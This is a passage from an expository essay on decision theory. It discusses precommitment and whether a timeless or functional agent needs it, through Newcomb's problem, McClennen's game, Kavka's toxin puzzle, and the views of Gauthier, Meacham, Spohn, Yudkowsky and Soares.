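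This result is awkward for Yudkowsky because he objects to causal theorists for imagining combinations that they can see are impossible before they have decided. If Suzie is certain that the list is true exactly when she lowers her hand, she can see in advance that she will not both raise it and win $10. Yet if she uses the diagram to decide, she has to count that outcome anyway.

She may be able to avoid the loss by asking how anyone knows that the list matches her choice. To compile it, someone must have worked out which ancient states lead to a lowered hand, a calculation that includes her own reasoning. The contents of the list then depend on her output, as the number in Gardner's box depends on the predictor who wrote it. When she supposes that she takes Bet 1, she should also suppose that the compiler wrote a different list, one that is false of the actual past, and she again prefers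 Bet 2. This is easy to suppose if the slip is still in Billy's pocket, but if she has already read it, she has to imagine that it contains something other than what she saw. If nobody did the calculation and the list matches her choice by luck, she has no reason to be certain that she will lose.

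## Does an agent that reasons this way still need to precommit?

A person who expects to face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday can predict her own choice, and because of that prediction she may buy a contract on Monday that binds her. By Wednesday, whether she bought the contract is a past event that depends on what she would choose that day, just as the predictor's forecast does. This is why a timeless agent can often, but not always, do without commitments that a causal agent would pay for.

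### The price of being trusted

Commitments differ in strength. Schwarz uses the word for what Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne called "binding", in which a person turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan whatever she knows or wants at the time. The lawyer's contract is weaker, because someone who signs it can still take both boxes and pay the penalty. A private resolution is weaker still.

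Yudkowsky discusses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which a player must give something up to precommit. The two players are Row, who chooses top or bottom, and Column, who chooses left or right. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays bottom | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

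Whatever Row does, Column gets one point more by playing right. Row expects her to do so and plays bottom, which gives him 2 instead of the 1 he would get from top. They end up with 2 each, although both would prefer top and left, which gives Row 4 and Column 3. The result is the same whether they move at the same time or Row moves first.

Suppose that Column can bind herself to play left, but doing so reduces her payoff from 3 to 2.8. Row sees that she is bound and plays top. Column gains by binding herself, since she would otherwise get 2, but she would get 3 if Row trusted her to play left without it.

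McClennen distinguishes two ways of handling this. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and plans around it. She knows she would play right if nothing stopped her, so she pays the fee. A resolute chooser decides to play left and then does so because that was her plan, even though without the plan she would prefer to play right. If Row knows she is resolute, she gets the full 3.

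Row must be able to verify the commitment in either case. He can inspect a device or read a contract, but a resolution is harder to check. Column's promise to play left is not enough, because a Column who intended to play right would make the same promise.

A causal theorist will want to know why a resolute Column should keep to her plan. If Row has chosen top, she can get 4 by playing right. McClennen's answer appeals to the plan itself, but a timeless Column does not need to have made one. Suppose that the players move together, and that Row chooses by working out what Column will do. When she considers playing right, she supposes that Row foresaw this and played bottom. If he forecasts her correctly with probability *q*, and plays top only when he expects left, her expected payoffs are:

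Left: *q* × 3 + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1 + 2*q*

Right: *q* × 2 + (1 − *q*) × 4 = 4 − 2*q*

Playing left is better when *q* is above 0.75. A timeless Column can work this out for the first time as she moves, without a commitment device or an earlier resolution.

### The earlier self as a predictor

Another player predicts the agent's choice in McClennen's game, but in a variation on Newcomb's problem the agent's earlier self does this.

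Suppose a shop sells a lock for $10,000 that will hold the transparent box shut. The agent visited the shop yesterday, before a perfect predictor forecast her choice. She knew herself well enough to be certain what she would try to do today, and she bought the lock only if she foresaw that she would otherwise take both boxes. Without it, a two-boxer would get $1,000, so the lock is well worth its price. Today she has forgotten whether she bought the lock and will find out only if she tries the lid.

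| What she would try to do today | What she did yesterday | What the predictor did | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Kept her money | Filled the opaque box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Bought the lock for $10,000 | Filled the opaque box | $990,000 |

If she is a causal theorist, she reasons today that the lock is either there or not. If it is there, trying the lid makes no difference, and if it is not, she gains the $1,000 inside. So she tries the lid. It is locked, because yesterday she foresaw that she would reason this way.

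A timeless agent treats yesterday's purchase as depending on her output, because her earlier self decided whether to buy the lock after predicting that output. When she supposes that she leaves the transparent box, she also supposes that she kept her $10,000, so she takes one box and ends up with $1,000,000.

Both kinds of agent find the million. The timeless agent ends up $10,000 richer only because it did not need the lock and so did not buy it in the shop.

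An agent does not need perfect self-knowledge. If yesterday's forecast of her own choice is right only 90% of the time, a one-boxer will buy an unnecessary lock 10% of the time, and her average payoff falls to $999,000. A two-boxer will fail to buy a necessary lock 10% of the time and then get only $1,000, so her average payoff is 0.9 × $990,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $891,100.

The purchase depends on today's choice only because a forecast of that choice led to it. If her employer had fitted locks for all its staff, or she had bought one on a whim, a timeless agent would hold that event fixed, just as she would hold a gene fixed. Being a one-boxer would then gain her nothing in the shop.

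Lewis's reply to the one-boxers, that the predictor rewards irrationality, is harder to defend here because the agent herself spent the $10,000, and she had the same aims and the same theory on both days. A causal theorist can still say that she had to spend it only because a predictor was going to reward people for leaving $1,000 behind. On that view, the lock is a reasonable expense, and a person who doesn't need it is lucky to have that character but no more rational.

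### The same decision on different days

Yudkowsky turns the complaint about dynamic inconsistency into a requirement for decision theories. If each decision leads to the same outcome no matter when the agent makes it, then she should prefer the same decision at all times.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor seems to meet the "if" part. Someone who settles on one box on Monday and keeps to it receives $1,000,000, as does someone who gives the matter no thought until Wednesday and then takes one box. Someone who decides on both boxes receives $1,000 on either day. Yet a causal agent prefers one box when deciding on Monday and both boxes when deciding on Wednesday. Evidential agents have a similar problem with Newcomb's Soda.

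Causal theorists reply that the two decisions have different effects, because only the earlier one helps cause the forecast. If "leads to" means "causes", the outcome of a decision depends on when she makes it, so her change of preference does not violate the condition.

The two sides read the condition differently, so it is not a neutral test that causal decision theory fails. Yudkowsky looks at what happens to people who decide in a certain way, while causal theorists look at what the act of deciding adds. But causal theorists do have to accept the awkward consequence that the timing of a decision matters only in the agent's own calculation, since the predictor pays early and late deciders alike.

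Precommitting can also cost a causal agent money. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the technical explanation site Arbital, gives an example. (The article uses "logical decision theory" as a name for the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT.) Before the predictor arrives, a causal agent pays an assistant $100 to stand beside her with a gun and threaten to shoot her if she takes the transparent box. After the prediction, she unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100. She pays, although she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. She then takes both boxes and goes home with $800, instead of the $1,000 she would have had if she had never hired the assistant.

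Arbital compares her with someone who pays a dollar to throw a switch and another dollar to throw it back, which behavioural economists regard as a sign of irrationality. A causal theorist can reply that something important changed between her two payments, because she could influence the prediction when she hired the assistant and no longer can. She also did not know about the second offer when she accepted the first.

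Ahmed makes a related argument that doesn't rely on precommitment. The simplest argument for taking both boxes assumes that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, which discusses his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed argues that any reason to accept this principle is equally a reason to accept a version about sequences of choices. He then presents puzzles in which causal decision theory appears to violate the second version, because an agent who follows the theory at each step ends up worse off than if she had followed another available sequence. If Ahmed is right, the causal theorist cannot use the simple argument to defend two-boxing and also dismiss the losses from such sequences as irrelevant.

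### Wanting to be a different kind of agent

An agent is reflectively consistent if, by her own standards, she would not want to replace how she makes decisions. Arbital argues that a dynamically inconsistent agent cannot be reflectively consistent. For example, on Monday, an agent who follows causal decision theory and expects to meet the predictor would want her Wednesday self to follow some other theory.

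Yudkowsky illustrates the alternative with two imaginary agents. Gloria needs no precommitment, because when she meets a problem she already acts as she would have wanted to commit to acting. Reena, a resolute chooser, resolves to do what Gloria would do.

If Reena keeps her resolution, an observer will see no difference in what the two of them choose. She still has her original theory of rational choice, but she no longer uses it to make choices. A causal theorist can say that it remains her standard of rationality because she used it to judge that the resolution was worth making. Arbital calls this unnecessarily complicated, with one theory of rational decisions and another of the useful irrationality that a rational person would impose on her future self. On the rival view, a single theory covers what she should do now and what she should want herself to do later.

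Consistency alone does not establish that a theory is right, and Arbital illustrates this with an absurd example. An agent who always chooses whichever option comes first in alphabetical order would choose "Alphabetical Decision Theory" over "Causal Decision Theory" and "Logical Decision Theory". Her rule is consistent with itself, but nobody should follow it. Arbital therefore treats coherence as an advantage only for a theory whose followers also do well and do not need false beliefs. Lewis and the one-boxers disagree about whether timeless agents do well in the relevant sense, so a committed two-boxer can admit that TDT is more coherent without accepting it.

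If Reena forms her resolution by causal reasoning, she has a reason to imitate Gloria only where the resolution itself can have a useful effect.

### What a causal agent would turn herself into

People can change their habits of thought only slowly and in part. A computer program might rewrite its decision procedure completely, and so might an uploaded person like Andy. If a causal agent gained this ability at 7 a.m. and expected to face Newcomb's problem later, she would adopt only part of TDT.

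Suppose two perfect predictors scan the agent, the first at 6 a.m. and the second at 8 a.m., and each then prepares a pair of boxes. Both know everything she will have done by the time she chooses, including any rewriting at 7 a.m., and what she will choose. At 9 a.m. she chooses from each pair, knowing which predictor prepared it.

When she considers the second predictor at 7 a.m., the scan has not happened yet, so the procedure she writes now will affect the forecast. A procedure that takes one box will bring her $1,000,000 and one that takes both will bring her $1,000, so she writes an instruction to take one box.

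She then considers the first predictor, who has already scanned her. Nothing she writes at 7 a.m. can causally affect this predictor's forecast, so she values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one, as she does in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. She writes an exception for the first predictor and takes both of that predictor's boxes at 9 a.m. The first predictor foresaw the exception and left the opaque box empty.

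| | From the 6 a.m. predictor | From the 8 a.m. predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal agent who does not rewrite herself | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Causal agent who rewrites herself at 7 a.m. | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Timeless agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The two predictors are equally well informed. As Arbital points out, a predictor who scans the agent before the change and one who scans her afterwards both expect her to use the same procedure at 9 a.m. They differ only in whether the agent, at 7 a.m., thinks she can affect their forecasts.

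She has a motive to write the exception because she does not yet reason timelessly at 7 a.m. A timeless reasoner would see that the first predictor foresaw what she would write, so leaving the exception out would go together with a full box. But such an agent would already be willing to take one box and would have no need to rewrite herself.

Supporters of logical decision theory call the resulting procedure "Son-of-CDT". The agent doesn't have to list the problems she might meet, because one general rule covers them. She treats correlations that arose after 7 a.m. as a timeless agent would, and earlier correlations as a causal agent would. She would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy of herself made at 8 a.m. and defect against a copy made at 6 a.m., even if the earlier copy had rewritten itself at 7 a.m. in exactly the same way. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any programs the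 new agent later writes will use the same cut-off, the moment when the original causal agent first wrote code.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein describe how much can depend on a missed opportunity. Their agent will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy and has two chances to modify itself.

1. The agent may modify itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may modify itself.
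4. The copies play, receiving 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect.

At the first step, a causal agent will make itself a cooperator, because the change will carry over to the copy and raise its payoff from 1 to 2. But if it misses that chance, it will refuse the same modification at the third step, because it then regards the other copy's decision as independent of its own, even though the two are certain to make the same choice.

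The agent wants the same things at both steps. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the way it imagines the alternatives changes, because it holds fixed everything it can't causally influence at the moment of choice, and it can influence less as time passes. By modifying itself, the agent stops this drift and keeps judging acts from the standpoint of the moment it made the modification. They regard paying for a precommitment as another way of doing the same thing.

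A causal theorist may be satisfied with this result, since the agent who rewrites herself at 7 a.m. has secured everything that, by causal standards, was still within her power. Soares and Fallenstein argue that making the change before anyone has studied her does not necessarily make the remaining loss small. Anyone who holds a copy of her original code can use it to predict her much later. The correlation between that copy and her current behaviour began before the modification, so she will go on treating such forecasts as fixed.

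A person who comes to accept TDT by another route has no such cut-off. Suppose a psychologist studied a woman when she was twenty, correctly predicted that Yudkowsky's arguments would persuade her at thirty, and filled a box because of what she would then decide. At thirty she takes one box, because the prediction depended on the reasoning she is now carrying out. It doesn't matter that she reasoned differently at twenty.

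### When a timeless agent should still bind herself

Yudkowsky and Soares' claim that their agents don't need binding precommitments holds when the other party can tell what the agent will decide. We can use McClennen's game to measure what happens when the other party's predictions are less reliable. Suppose again that Row forecasts Column with accuracy *q*, and that Column can pay 0.2 for a device that Row can inspect.

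| Row's accuracy (*q*) | Left, no device | Right, no device | Left, with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |

When Row is right 80% of the time, a timeless Column will play left whether or not she has the device, so she doesn't need it to control herself. She should buy it anyway, because it removes Row's doubts. She does better by saving the fee only when he is right more than 90% of the time.

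This is why someone who would certainly repay a loan because she uses TDT may still have to offer the bank her house as security. A loan officer who has met her for an hour cannot follow her reasoning closely enough to tell her from an applicant who will default.

An agent whose desires will change has a different reason to bind herself. A woman of thirty might want to leave her savings to a hospital but expect that by sixty she will want to spend them on a yacht. At sixty she will have different aims and so run a different computation, and she may follow TDT perfectly and still buy the yacht. If her younger self cares enough about the hospital, she should put the money in a trust. Ulysses needs his ropes for a similar reason, because the Sirens' song will change what he wants.

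Even with stable desires, an agent may fail to do what she has decided. Suppose she always concludes that she should take only the opaque box, but one time in five she gives in to an impulse and grabs the transparent one as well. A perfect predictor foresees these lapses and leaves the opaque box empty each time. On average she receives 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $1,000 = $800,200. A lock on the transparent box would raise this to $1,000,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $199,800 for it.

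She should pay the same amount even if the shop opens only after the predictor has left. Her reasoning also determines whether she buys the lock, and the predictor will have foreseen that too. A causal agent would refuse the lock at that stage, even for free, because it could only stop her from taking the $1,000.

An agent may also have a reason to precommit if she expects to learn, before she chooses, what a predictor has done. The 2010 version of TDT updates on observations, so once she learns this, she may no longer choose as she would have wished beforehand.

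Finally, some rewards depend on how an agent decides. Arbital imagines a being called Upsilon, who fills the opaque box only for agents who choose an option because it comes first in alphabetical order. "One-boxing" comes before "two-boxing", so an alphabetical agent takes one box and finds a million dollars. A timeless agent also takes one box but finds it empty, because she chose it for a different reason. Arbital does not consider this a fair test of a decision theory, since the payoff depends on more than what the agent is disposed to do. But a timeless agent who heard about Upsilon early enough, and who could change how she makes decisions, would have reason to become an alphabetical agent, because she would then get the million dollars.

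## If committing would have been rational, is it rational to act as if one had?

A timeless agent who hears about Upsilon in time has reason to become an alphabetical agent, but alphabetical order is still a bad reason for choosing anything. So even Yudkowsky's supporters can accept that an agent can have good reason to adopt an irrational way of choosing. Causal theorists think one-boxing is an example. They agree that the agent should commit herself to it on Monday if she can, but deny that this gives her any reason to take one box on Wednesday if she is still free to take both.

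### From binding to acting

Yudkowsky and Soares think she does have a reason. They give their argument for a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but it has the same form in the ordinary version:

1. If an agent can bind herself to taking one box before the prediction, she should.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had.
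3. So it is rational to take one box, even for an agent who never bound herself.

The two camps hardly differ over step 1, so the argument depends on step 2.

Step 2 does not hold in general. Suppose a householder should have bought fire insurance in January but forgot. After a fire in June, she should not spend money as though an insurer were about to pay her, because behaving like an insured person does not lead to the payout that buying insurance would have. Causal theorists similarly argue that leaving $1,000 behind on Wednesday does not help to fill the opaque box, although signing the lawyer's contract on Monday would have.

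Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the act itself is what matters in practice. Newcomb's predictor rewards people who are going to take one box, and a contract matters to her only as evidence that they will. If someone takes one box without having signed anything, there is still a 99% chance that she predicted it and filled the box. An insurer, by contrast, pays nothing to people who only behave as though they had a policy. Step 2 is therefore most plausible when the benefit of committing comes from the behaviour that the commitment secures.

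A causal theorist can agree that it is good to be someone who will predictably take one box, and still think that such a person makes a mistake when she reaches the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the argument from precommitment has force because agents who act as if they had precommitted get more of what they want. They add that everyone would be pleased to learn that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide books containing the correct theory of rationality from their children.

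But a parent who hopes for such a daughter is in the same position as the agent on Monday. If a rich eccentric left money only to people who believed in ghosts, a parent might be glad to have a daughter who believed in them, even though her belief would still be false. A causal theorist thinks that one-boxing can likewise be a mistake even when it is profitable.

### Why advice might change after the prediction

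In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess (2004) divides the problem at the moment when the predictor obtains her information. Before then, you can influence what goes into the opaque box, so you should commit yourself to taking it alone. Afterwards, he thinks, the evidence clearly supports taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares report that James Joyce, who wrote *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, also accepted in a 2015 conversation that rational advice can be inconsistent over time.

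This position is more defensible than the label "inconsistent" implies, because the agent's advice to herself changes only because she can bring about less on Wednesday than on Monday. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a decision procedure rational only if the best theory of rational action endorses it. Burgess and Joyce can reply that a theory of rational acts need not recommend that everyone be the kind of person who performs them.

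The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) defended a general form of this last point in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*. He argued that it can be in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to make ourselves acquire it, but still irrational to act on it.

His best-known example, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It was rational to take the drug, but few people would call the man's behaviour under its influence rational.

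A timeless decision theorist can accept this verdict. The robber gives up because he sees the man's state, and none of the strange things the man then does benefits him. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, fills the box because of the particular act she expects. The robbery therefore shows that a useful disposition can produce irrational acts, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is one of them. A closer test would be a case where the benefit depends on whether someone intends a particular act.

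### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published such a case in 1983. It grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, where a government may want to intend a retaliation that it would have no reason to carry out.

A billionaire offers a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check her intention. She does not have to drink it to get the money, which will arrive hours before she would drink, and she is free to change her mind. The puzzle excludes devices such as a side-contract with a penalty for not drinking.

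Suppose that a day of illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000.

| | Intends at midnight to drink | Does not intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| Does not drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Whatever the scanner found, she is $10,000 better off if she doesn't drink. She can work this out tonight, so she knows she won't drink tomorrow. Kavka concluded that a rational person in her position cannot form the intention to drink, because nobody can sincerely intend to do something they know they won't do. She therefore gets nothing, even though she would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars.

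In a later paper, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) compares the two puzzles. He thinks both show that you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. The million gives the woman a reason to have the intention, but by the afternoon it gives her no reason to drink.

For a timeless agent, the answer depends on how the intention comes about. To intend sincerely to drink, she must expect that she will, which means working out tonight what she will decide tomorrow. Her midnight self is then a predictor of her afternoon self. Suppose that the scanner's reading matches her eventual choice with probability *q*:

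Drink: *q* × $1,000,000 − $10,000

Don't drink: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000

Drinking is better when *q* is above 0.505. So she can expect to drink, and therefore intend to drink, without a contract or any special strength of will.

This calculation assumes that her intention depends on her afternoon reasoning. If a hypnotist had planted the intention, she would not drink. The calculation also assumes that she has not looked at her bank balance before she decides. Once she knows that the money is there, the 2010 version of TDT takes that into account, and she may no longer see any reason to drink.

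### Gauthier's defence of the useful disposition

David Gauthier also thought that the woman should drink, but for another reason. He held that a rational person tries to make her life go as well as possible within the limits of her sincere commitments. If she formed the intention last night, she can no longer rationally consider not drinking. The best life still compatible with her commitment includes a million dollars and a day of illness.

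Gauthier's answer follows from a broader theory he published in 1986. On this theory, a disposition to choose is rational if a person who has it can expect at least as much utility from her choices as she could with any other disposition. Acts that express a rational disposition are also rational, even when another act would serve the agent better at that moment. As Parfit describes it, Gauthier was thinking of agreements between people who cannot always hide their intentions. Others will make agreements with someone who is really trustworthy and avoid someone who plans to cheat, so being trustworthy benefits a person. Gauthier inferred that it is rational to keep a promise even when one knows that doing so will be worse for oneself.

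Parfit rejects that inference and points out that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. This raises a difficulty for Gauthier in Newcomb's problem. On Monday, the best disposition is to take one box. Once the predictor has left, a causal theorist will say that the best disposition from then on is to take both. Gauthier's theory gives the same advice as causal decision theory if the disposition has to be useful now. If it only has to have been useful earlier, he needs to explain which earlier time counts and why the disposition that was best then should still guide the choice.

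His answer to the toxin puzzle also requires an actual commitment. A woman who formed no intention at night to drink the toxin has no commitment to honour the next afternoon. Andy, who first hears of Newcomb's problem at 8 a.m., has made no commitment about boxes either, though he may have a general disposition that determines his choice.

In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) groups Gauthier with McClennen as "non-classical" theorists. They accept that rational agents maximize, but deny that agents should maximize from the standpoint of the present. Greene complains that such theorists have defined "transparent" agents badly, by what others can see of their beliefs, dispositions or intentions. He argues that what matters is whether others can reliably predict what the agent will do.

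TDT starts from that kind of prediction, so it can avoid the question of which disposition was useful when. A timeless agent facing the boxes does not argue that she should take one box because a one-boxing disposition is worth having. Parfit's objection therefore doesn't affect her reasoning, although anyone who thinks she should hold the prediction fixed will reject that reasoning anyway.

### What one would have bound oneself to do

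Some defenders of standard decision theory blame its bad results on the agent's inability to bind herself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this view in 2004, and one of their examples involves no predictor.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes within two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. But if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will lose her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. One piece can't change whether the number she accepts is finite or infinite, so whatever she does about the others, she gains by accepting the piece in front of her. She accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0, and accepting only the first hundred almost 1.

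If Eve could bind herself in advance, she would commit to stopping somewhere. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that nothing is wrong with her decision theory, and that her situation leaves people who cannot bind themselves open to exploitation.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this excuse. Giving Eve a way to bind herself adds options and so creates a different problem, and success in that problem does not make up for failure in the original. Omniscience would be useful too, he remarks, but we do not ignore a theory's bad results because an omniscient agent would avoid them. He does accept that a bad result is not a mark against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But he constructs a theory that avoids Eve's disaster without binding.

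He calls it cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. A comprehensive strategy, S, specifies an act for every decision problem that she could face. She ranks strategies by

P₀(w₁ : S) × u₀(w₁) + … + P₀(wₙ : S) × u₀(wₙ)

where w₁ to wₙ are the ways the world might be, u₀ gives her initial utilities, and P₀(w : S) is her initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows S. She then finds a strategy with the highest total and performs the act that it specifies for her current problem. Eve may therefore stop after a finite number of pieces. She needs no earlier plan, foresight or willpower, which is how Meacham distinguishes his theory from those of Gauthier and McClennen.

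Critics asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs when she now knows more. He replies that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the critics are assuming that his theory is wrong. If they want evidence for the theory, he points to its verdicts, some of which are more intuitive than the standard ones. He also notes that the strategy can require different actions depending on what she has learned. So he defends the theory by its verdicts in particular cases, not by a general principle that people should do whatever they would have benefited from committing to.

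Some cases count against cohesive decision theory, as he acknowledges. An alcoholic enjoys the company at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even though she expects to drink. A timeless agent can avoid this mistake. If she foresees that a craving will lead her to drink later in the evening, she can treat that lapse as a fact about her circumstances, since her present reasoning will not control what she does then.

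The word "initial" causes difficulties too. If it refers to a person's first beliefs, it seems arbitrary to give them such authority. Meacham prefers the beliefs that she ought to have had before receiving any evidence. He also describes a version that uses her current utilities instead of her initial ones. The two versions may differ on how the woman who wanted at thirty to support a hospital and wants at sixty to buy a yacht should use her savings.

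Meacham allows the agent to evaluate strategies with either a causal or an evidential version of P₀(w : S), and the two can disagree about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. As Meacham points out, a causal agent who can bind herself at any point in her life still cannot affect that forecast, so she will take both boxes and receive $1,000.

This limits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from precommitment. Against such a predictor, step 1 fails by causal standards, because a causal agent would never have wanted to bind herself. A timeless agent still takes one box, provided the predictor worked out how she would later reason. Timeless decision theory therefore requires more than keeping the commitments a causal agent would have made.

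### A causal theorist who takes one box

Meacham asks what the agent would have decided earlier, whereas Wolfgang Spohn suggests that she may actually have decided earlier without noticing. Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but came to find the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that a causal theorist should take one box and drink the toxin.

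He separates the act, such as picking up a box, from the decision, by which he means the whole state of belief, desire and intention that causes the act. Causal diagrams usually merge the two. If the decision comes early enough, it can also cause the prediction.

In his version of the toxin puzzle, the prize is $10,000 and a "cerebroscope" reads the person's intention. A person who decides before midnight, in his sense, settles the matter so firmly that she will not reconsider it. Deciding to drink therefore causes the device to register her intention and causes her to drink the next day. She should count both effects when choosing what to decide, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. So she decides to drink, and at noon she simply does it. All of this is ordinary causation, and none of it runs backwards in time.

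Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the decision causes both the prediction and the act. The philosopher Ellery Eells instead explained the match between prediction and act by an unknown common cause, which he thought could influence the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. On his account, once she knows what those are, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn replaces the unknown cause with the decision itself.

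Spohn uses smoking to show what difference this makes. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that does not involve smoking, Spohn says that a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. An ordinary causal theorist will find this odd, because a person who already has the desire cannot undo its effects by refusing a cigarette, just as someone already at the boxes cannot fill an empty one by leaving the other behind.

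Spohn admits that his account of Newcomb's problem may have a weak point. People usually picture the agent hearing about the boxes, deliberating and only then deciding, which is too late to influence the predictor. He suggests that a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. He compares this to how most people have never considered whether polar bears live in Africa, but their answer was settled before anyone asked.

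Spohn's claim that the decision causes the prediction is believable if the predictor relies on a lasting trait, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain way. It is less believable if the agent was undecided until the last minute, and it cannot be right if the predictor made her forecast before the agent existed, because there was then no decision to cause it. TDT covers that case because the predictor can work out the result of a calculation before the agent performs it. But Spohn never has to suppose that a fixed computation has a different output from the one it actually has, which is the step TDT has most trouble explaining.

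Other philosophers also defend one-boxing but explain it differently. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a rational person's intentions and other mental states fit together over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which has to continue after the ball has left the club. On their account, this coherence over time connects the player's choice with the prediction through a common cause. Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replies to Spohn by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal diagram, and also concludes that the player should take one box. This approach more closely resembles Yudkowsky's, which adds a node for the result of a calculation.

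| | Why the agent should act as if committed | What must have happened earlier |
|---|---|---|
| McClennen | It was her plan | She made the plan |
| Gauthier | It expresses a disposition or commitment worth having | She acquired the disposition or made the commitment |
| Meacham | It belongs to the strategy that looks best from her initial beliefs | Nothing |
| Spohn | Her decision causes both the prediction and the act | She made the decision, perhaps without noticing |
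| Yudkowsky | The prediction varies with the output of her reasoning | Someone ran or worked out that reasoning |

### Does it matter who ends up richer?

These theorists are all partly responding to the fact that one-boxers leave with more money. Lewis replied that the predictor had decided to reward irrationality. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that two-boxers can describe the situation without contradicting themselves. He thinks two-boxers do better to show that the same argument would also count against their opponents.

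He takes an example from Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. You can bet on either team in each game.

| | If your team wins | If your team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you are going to win it. A causal theorist ignores the prediction because it reveals nothing about what causes the result. He bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win nine bets and lose one, which leaves him $7 ahead. An evidential theorist bets on the Red Sox whichever prediction she hears, because she would then win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. She can expect to finish $7 behind.

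So nobody can defend evidential decision theory just by pointing to the money its followers win. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and argue that functional decision theory (FDT) does well both in cases where causal decision theory fails and in cases where evidential decision theory fails.

Two-boxers can also ask how much of an agent's gain her act caused. The LessWrong post *Why one-box?* raises this question while granting one-boxers that rationality is about winning, and that winning means getting the most utility. Taking the transparent box causes a gain of $1,000, and leaving it causes none. The one-boxer's million came from being a certain type of person when the predictor examined her. By this measure, two-boxers make better decisions even though one-boxers end up richer.

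Yudkowsky and Soares think the complaint about rewarding irrationality begs the question, because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is what the two sides disagree about. The complaint might still explain why a theory already known to be bad does well in one strange case, as alphabetical choice does with Upsilon.

They also offer an informal test for setting aside strange cases. A problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, and not on how she reaches her decision. It would be unfair to scan someone's brain, discover that she follows causal decision theory and punish her for it, or to reward her for what she would do in some other problem. Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons. They say that FDT appears to do at least as well as its rivals whenever a problem is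 fair and the agent's beliefs are accurate, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it does worse.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that shows this definition needs work. Someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on acts, but the FDT agent always loses, while a causal or evidential agent might win. They find this unfair. They would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a causal agent whose opponent keeps a copy of the causal agent, but they know of no general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another.

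Schwarz doubts that Newcomb's problem differs from cases that one-boxers would dismiss. In a variant called Newcomb's Revenge, the predicting demon gives the million to agents he believes are disposed to two-box. Schwarz says the two cases look completely analogous, since each rewards a disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that in the original problem the agent is rewarded for the choice she now faces. If the demon rewards her for what she would do in a different problem, his game fails their test.

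The test answers the charge that the predictor is biased against a particular way of thinking. But a causal theorist can accept that the problem is fair in this sense and still take both boxes, because she thinks she can still control only her act, not the prediction.

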